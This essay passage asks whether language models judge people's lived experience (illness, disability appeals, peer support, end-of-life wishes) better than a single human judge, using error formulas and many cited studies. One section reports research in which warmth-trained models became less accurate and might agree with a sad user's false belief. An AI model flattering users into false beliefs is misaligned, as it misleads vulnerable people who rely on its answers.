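| Checking against records | Only if the corpus contains the records | If the user supplies them or the model can search for them |

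During training, a model cannot ask the woman with the spinal injury what the consultant did next, and she never finds out what it learned from her post. If the bereaved man were talking to the model, it could ask him what changed when his father died, then summarize his answer and ask whether the summary was right. His correction would improve the rest of that conversation, but normally would not change what the model had learned from thousands of similar posts.

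Silence is harder to imitate. A text chatbot replies when the user sends a message, so it can't wait with them while they decide whether to go on. It can only keep its reply short and leave room for them to say more.

Records also need to be read with care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' files matched their stated wishes in only 30.2 percent of cases. Patients are a better source than their files on what they want, though the files are good evidence of when they entered hospital.

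Developers have already built tools for some of this work. In *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, Beltoft and Galke (2025) describe an AI interviewer that generates follow-up questions while a researcher controls how far it goes. They support such tools but oppose using a model's answers in place of participants' own, because a model has no life to report on and may fluently repeat outdated views. That objection doesn't apply to an AI interviewer, since the participant still supplies the account.

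### Helpers who have been through it themselves

Peer specialists have lived with mental illness or addiction themselves, and their job is to support others who do. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) asked 16 peer specialists and 10 people who used their services in New Jersey to discuss comic strips about an AI system that would recommend support.

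Participants said that models slip into clinical terms such as "patient", "compliance" and "treatment", whereas peer specialists prefer "service user", "choice" and "recovery journey". Clinical terms can change the moral content of an account. Suppose a woman says she stopped taking her tablets because they made her too drowsy to look after her son. Summarizing this as "non-compliance" implies that she did something wrong and leaves out her reason.

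They also worried about advice that ignores poverty. One peer specialist pointed out that "get 8 hours of sleep" is useless to someone who doesn't know where they will sleep that night. Another described recommendations for services in the next town, where no bus goes. A third thought models "just focus on the middle class".

The study recorded participants' opinions of such systems and did not measure what models wrote. Ten of the peer specialists seldom used generative AI in their work, and none of the service users had used it in peer support. Researchers could check the complaint about language fairly easily by giving models real requests for support and counting the clinical terms in their replies. Participants also saw advantages, including plain summaries of complicated information and a gentle tone. Several wanted peer specialists to help train and test any such system, and to hear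 a person's story before consulting it.

One peer specialist said that people in distress sometimes describe events that don't make sense, and that "you have to believe them" and keep helping. The worry was that this would confuse an AI system. Laub faced much the same problem with the four chimneys. A peer specialist can accept a confused story as a sign of what someone is going through and still check the dates before filling in a housing application, because the person could lose the apartment if the dates are wrong.

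## Is a model better informed than one human judge?

Suppose the benefits office stops paying the man with multiple sclerosis, and he appeals. One member of the appeal panel has never had the disease, but an old friend of hers has. She has to judge how people with the disease usually manage, how this man is managing, and what the state owes him. A language model could know more than she does about one of these questions and less about another.

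### One friend's story against a large corpus

Imagine a scale from 0 to 100 for how well people with the disease manage. People's scores have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 20 points. If someone estimates the group's average from accounts, the expected squared error is

*bias² + variance ÷ m*

The bias is how far off the accounts are on average, for example because people in distress post more often. The variance is 20², or 400. *m* is the number of independent accounts the evidence is worth, which can be far below the number of posts because writers share mistakes. The square root of the result is the typical error.

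The panel member has one friend's story, so *m* is 1. If that friend is no more likely than anyone else to be managing well or badly, the panel member's bias is 0 and her typical error is 20 points. Suppose the model's corpus is worth 100 independent accounts but makes people seem 15 points worse off than they are. The model's typical error is then the square root of 225 + 4, or about 15 points. With a bias of 25 points, it is about 25. More posts would barely help in either case, since they could only reduce the 4. The model is more accurate than one friend's story if its bias is below about 20 points. Two unbiased friends would give the panel member a typical error of about 14 points, slightly better than the model with the 15-point bias.

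Biases this large are realistic. Keough's simulated Medicaid enrollees scored 4.21 points too high on a 24-point depression scale, which is about 18 points on a scale of 100. But people with no friend to learn from can do worse. In the dialysis study, healthy people underestimated patients' mood by the equivalent of 27 points. The panel member's friend could also mislead her if he is a lawyer who can afford a cleaner and a driver.

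When she turns to the man himself, the spread between people returns. Even if she knew the group's average exactly, she would typically be wrong about him by 20 points, because he is not the average. The expected squared error is now

*bias² + variance ÷ m + variance*

| Basis for the estimate | Typical error about the group's average | Typical error about one man |
|---|---|---|
| One friend's story, no bias | 20 | 28 |
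| Corpus worth 100 accounts, bias of 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Corpus worth 100 accounts, bias of 25 | 25 | 32 |
| The group's exact average | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a woman judging a man's experience asks him about it, and his answer is typically off by 10 points because he slept badly or wants to seem cheerful. Her error is then 10 points, compared with 25 for the model, so asking him is usually more accurate. In a benefits appeal he has a reason to describe his worst days, but the model, though less biased, would be more accurate only if his answer were off by more than 25 points.

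### How a kind of life usually goes

In the life-satisfaction study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, four language models predicted survey answers less accurately than ordinary regressions did. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average and the regressions by 1.37. The regressions had an advantage because they had been fitted to 80 percent of the survey and then used to predict the rest. Their remaining error suggests how much people with similar profiles differ. The language models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, who are often the people a government most wants to find.

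The models also made countries look too similar. Average satisfaction, adjusted for personal circumstances such as health and income, ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. They missed the high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and much of the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which fits the explanation that fewer people there had written anything for the models to learn from. Extra income also goes with a larger gain in satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models' estimates showed nearly the same gain everywhere.

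To find out how models generalize, the researchers put fabricated research papers into the prompt. In one version, the papers reported that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers then asked about traits that no paper mentioned and whose wording fell between these two, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually with the wording, and reversing the papers' findings reversed the shift. Claude's predictions moved much less.

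A person might also guess that a dragon is like a dinosaur, so this is not obviously a mistake. It becomes a mistake when people use similar words to describe different experiences. Some people with multiple sclerosis have attacks and then recover for months, while others get steadily worse. A model could apply what it learned about one group to the other because both write about fatigue, numbness and walking sticks.

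Claude had estimated that people in four sub-Saharan countries were about as satisfied as Americans, or more so. Telling it that people in sub-Saharan countries are less satisfied only partly corrected those estimates. The study did not ask people to make the same predictions, so it can't show that the panel member would do better, and she may be even less informed about Ethiopia than the models are.

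*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with individual people. It used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do 37 things in 15 places, such as crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 combinations from 0 to 9, and the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every combination. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96 percent of the participants.

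The participants had a harder job because they gave their own opinions and weren't asked to guess the average. A man who hates selfies may know that most people don't mind them. The result does confirm that one person's view is a poor estimate of a group's, as the formula predicts for a single account. But it concerns a subject that Americans write about often, so it is weak evidence about a hardship that few people describe.

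The models made similar mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the movies as much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because "mumble" is usually a criticism, although mumbling disturbs others less than talking. Across all 555 combinations, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. By the formula for correlated accounts, four such models provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, so the panel member would learn much less from asking a second chatbot than from an independent second opinion.

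### How one person is doing

Models seem to learn little about an individual from a list of facts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many had a low average error because they stayed close to the population's average, and GPT-4 was the most convincing of a few limited exceptions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave a model detailed records of real people and asked it to answer new questions as they would. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the model scored 0.748 with the full records and 0.746 with only demographic details. The average correlation between its answers and the real person's was 0.197.

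Part of the difficulty is that facts about people only partly predict how satisfied they are with their lives. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Standard facts like age, income and health accounted for at most 14 percent of the differences in life satisfaction. Nearly everything in the surveys, including personality and the quality of relationships where available, accounted for around 30 percent. In the worked example, that would reduce the typical error about one man from 20 points to about 17. How far people's answers change when researchers ask them again suggests that 30 percent is roughly half of what anyone could predict. Some of that change is noise, but some reflects changes in people's lives, which only a new answer would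 reveal.

The person's own words help much more. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.8 between models' estimates and people's well-being scores when the transcripts contained plenty of information. However, the models systematically underestimated well-being.

Models and people now perform similarly when they judge from the same text. The newest comparison, *PerSo* (October 2026), tested how well both infer what people in real attempts at persuasion believe, feel and intend. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 2 percentage points below the best human participant on beliefs, 4.5 below on intentions and 6 below on emotions. An ordinary judge might well do worse than the model, since it was compared with the best participant. Small models did very poorly on emotions, and two of them scored below chance.

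Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, used material closer to first-person accounts. They gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The models judged the tellers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students did, even though some of the students watched the videos and could also use faces and voices.

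Models also do well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81 percent on five such tests, compared with 56 percent for people. But the questions on those tests have official right answers, unlike the case of the man at the appeal.

The writer of a real post is usually the best authority on what they felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Five models then labeled the same posts. So did two groups of other people, one that shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and one that differed on at least two of these. The table shows what share of the emotions these models and people named matched the writer's, what share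 of the writer's emotions they found, and a score that combines the two.

| Who read the posts | Named emotions that were right | Writer's emotions found | Combined score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |
| People similar to the writer | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People different from the writer | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |

The models were ahead because they found more of the writers' emotions. When they named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than people similar to the writer. Those people also matched or beat the models on grief and sadness, which matter most here. All three groups did badly. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smile and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have worked out. These models are now old, but a better model would still have only the same post to work from.

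There is less evidence on predicting what patients would want. Across the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, relatives' agreement with patients ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' wishes better or worse than relatives do. It also cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their wishes unpredictably, which limits how accurate AI or relatives can be.

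An AI system can ask people about their wishes before predicting them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to represent their wishes about future care, and reported 86.7 percent agreement with it. This figure can't be compared with the relatives' 71 percent, because the participants had been telling the agent what they wanted. But it suggests that an agent can retain what someone tells it, which gives it an advantage over relatives who never discussed those wishes with the person.

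### What the state owes him

Even if the panel member learns exactly how the man is managing, she still has to decide whether he should get the money. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes a similar distinction for patients who can't decide for themselves, separating the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that doctors ought to follow that choice. Better predictions improve only the answer to the factual question.

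The error formula does not help with the moral question, because there is no measured score to compare an answer with. If a model reported that 80 percent of people would refuse the man, those people could all be wrong. A model may still have more information than the panel member about the rules, earlier decisions and claimants' objections. But she can hear both the man and the assessor, and may discover that the assessor never asked about the man's bad days.

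People who have made medical decisions for others seem to want predictions as evidence and to keep the decision themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 such people about software that would estimate a patient's wishes. Twenty-one supported it, but a major theme was that the relative should determine how to decide. The other five would not use it because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, so even a perfect prediction of the patient's wishes would not have answered their question. Some interviewees worried that hospitals might use the software to deny expensive care.

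A fair comparison of moral judgment would give panel members the same altered cases that the model gets in the proposed test of moral understanding. If a panel member and the model both wrongly blamed the assessor who had a good reason to repeat a question, the panel member would have no advantage over the model.

### A kind answer and a correct one

Models' replies often sound more compassionate than people's. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts asking for support. On average, readers rated the models' replies 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the human replies 3.71. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a 2023 study in which clinicians rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent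 of physicians' answers.

Such ratings measure how a reply comes across, and things unrelated to understanding can change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic regardless of content. Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, all using AI-written replies. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), people found identical replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written.

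People may also understand more than they express. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to support a chatbot that described realistic troubles. Participants said they felt empathy but systematically failed to put it into words. A doctor's curt reply is therefore weak evidence that she has misjudged the patient.

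Making a model sound kinder can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. Error rates on questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The warm models' error rates were 11.9 points higher than the original models' when the user's message expressed sadness, and 6.8 points higher when the same questions included nothing personal. Training two of the models to sound cold caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so the warmth itself seems to have been responsible.

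These were questions with checkable answers, not judgments about someone's life. But a sad user who states a false belief is much like a newly ill man who writes that nobody with his disease keeps a job. A warm reply might agree with him, and he would probably rate it highly.

### Breadth against depth

A defender of the model can point out that the panel member has only one friend with multiple sclerosis. If he works full time, she may suspect anyone with the condition who doesn't. A model has learned from accounts by people who work, people who can't and people whose ability to work changes from week to week, so no one person's experience dominates. It also doesn't lose patience after a long morning of appeals.

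The panel member could reply that a model isn't impartial just because it has no life history. If it underestimates how well people manage, it will do so in every appeal where someone consults it. A hundred panel members with different friends also make mistakes, but different ones, so some claimants do better than they should and others worse. With one model, the same kind of claimant could lose every time. But a consistent error is easier to find and correct than a hundred different ones, provided that somebody compares the model's estimates with claimants' own reports.

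The first argument for the human judge is that she can know a person in depth. Over twenty years, her friend has told her things he would never post online, and she has seen him cancel dinner at the last minute. She can ask the man whose case she is deciding what happens the day after he walks to the shop, and notice if he hesitates. She also has to give reasons for her decision, which he can challenge in a higher court.

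A judge may know a friend's experience in depth without knowing the claimant's, and her knowledge of the friend may make her overconfident. A model can also ask the claimant questions, if its developer has designed it to and he is willing to talk to it. The judge's answerability is harder to replace. It doesn't by itself make her more accurate, but it gives her a reason to check, and it gives the claimant someone who must respond if she is wrong. A developer can correct a model after complaints, but the claimant still needs his own case decided properly, and he may never learn that the model influenced it.

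### Using both

The panel member could average the model's estimate with her own, based on her friend's story. If the two errors are unrelated and the model's bias is 15 points, the typical error about how people usually manage falls to about 12.5, compared with 15 for the model alone and 20 for the friend's story alone. If the bias is 25 points, the typical error of the average is 16, which is still better than either alone. The gain shrinks if her friend learned what to expect from the same forums as the model, or if she reads the model's answer before forming her own estimate, so she should write hers down first.

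Averaging is a bad idea once she has asked the man about himself. If his answer is typically off by 10 points and the less biased model's estimate for him is typically off by 25, the average of the two is typically off by 13.5, so averaging leaves her worse informed than his answer alone would. The best combination gives his answer about 86 percent of the weight, and it reduces the error only from 10 to 9.3.

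The model is more useful for deciding what to ask. It could suggest that she ask about heat, which makes many people's symptoms worse, or about how long he needs to recover after a task. Her friend may never have mentioned either. In the study of 50 pairs listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, discussing the patient's preferences beforehand was associated with a 29 percent increase in relatives' accuracy, which suggests that asking a good question may help more than getting another estimate. She can then describe the model's general picture to the man and ask him where it doesn't fit.
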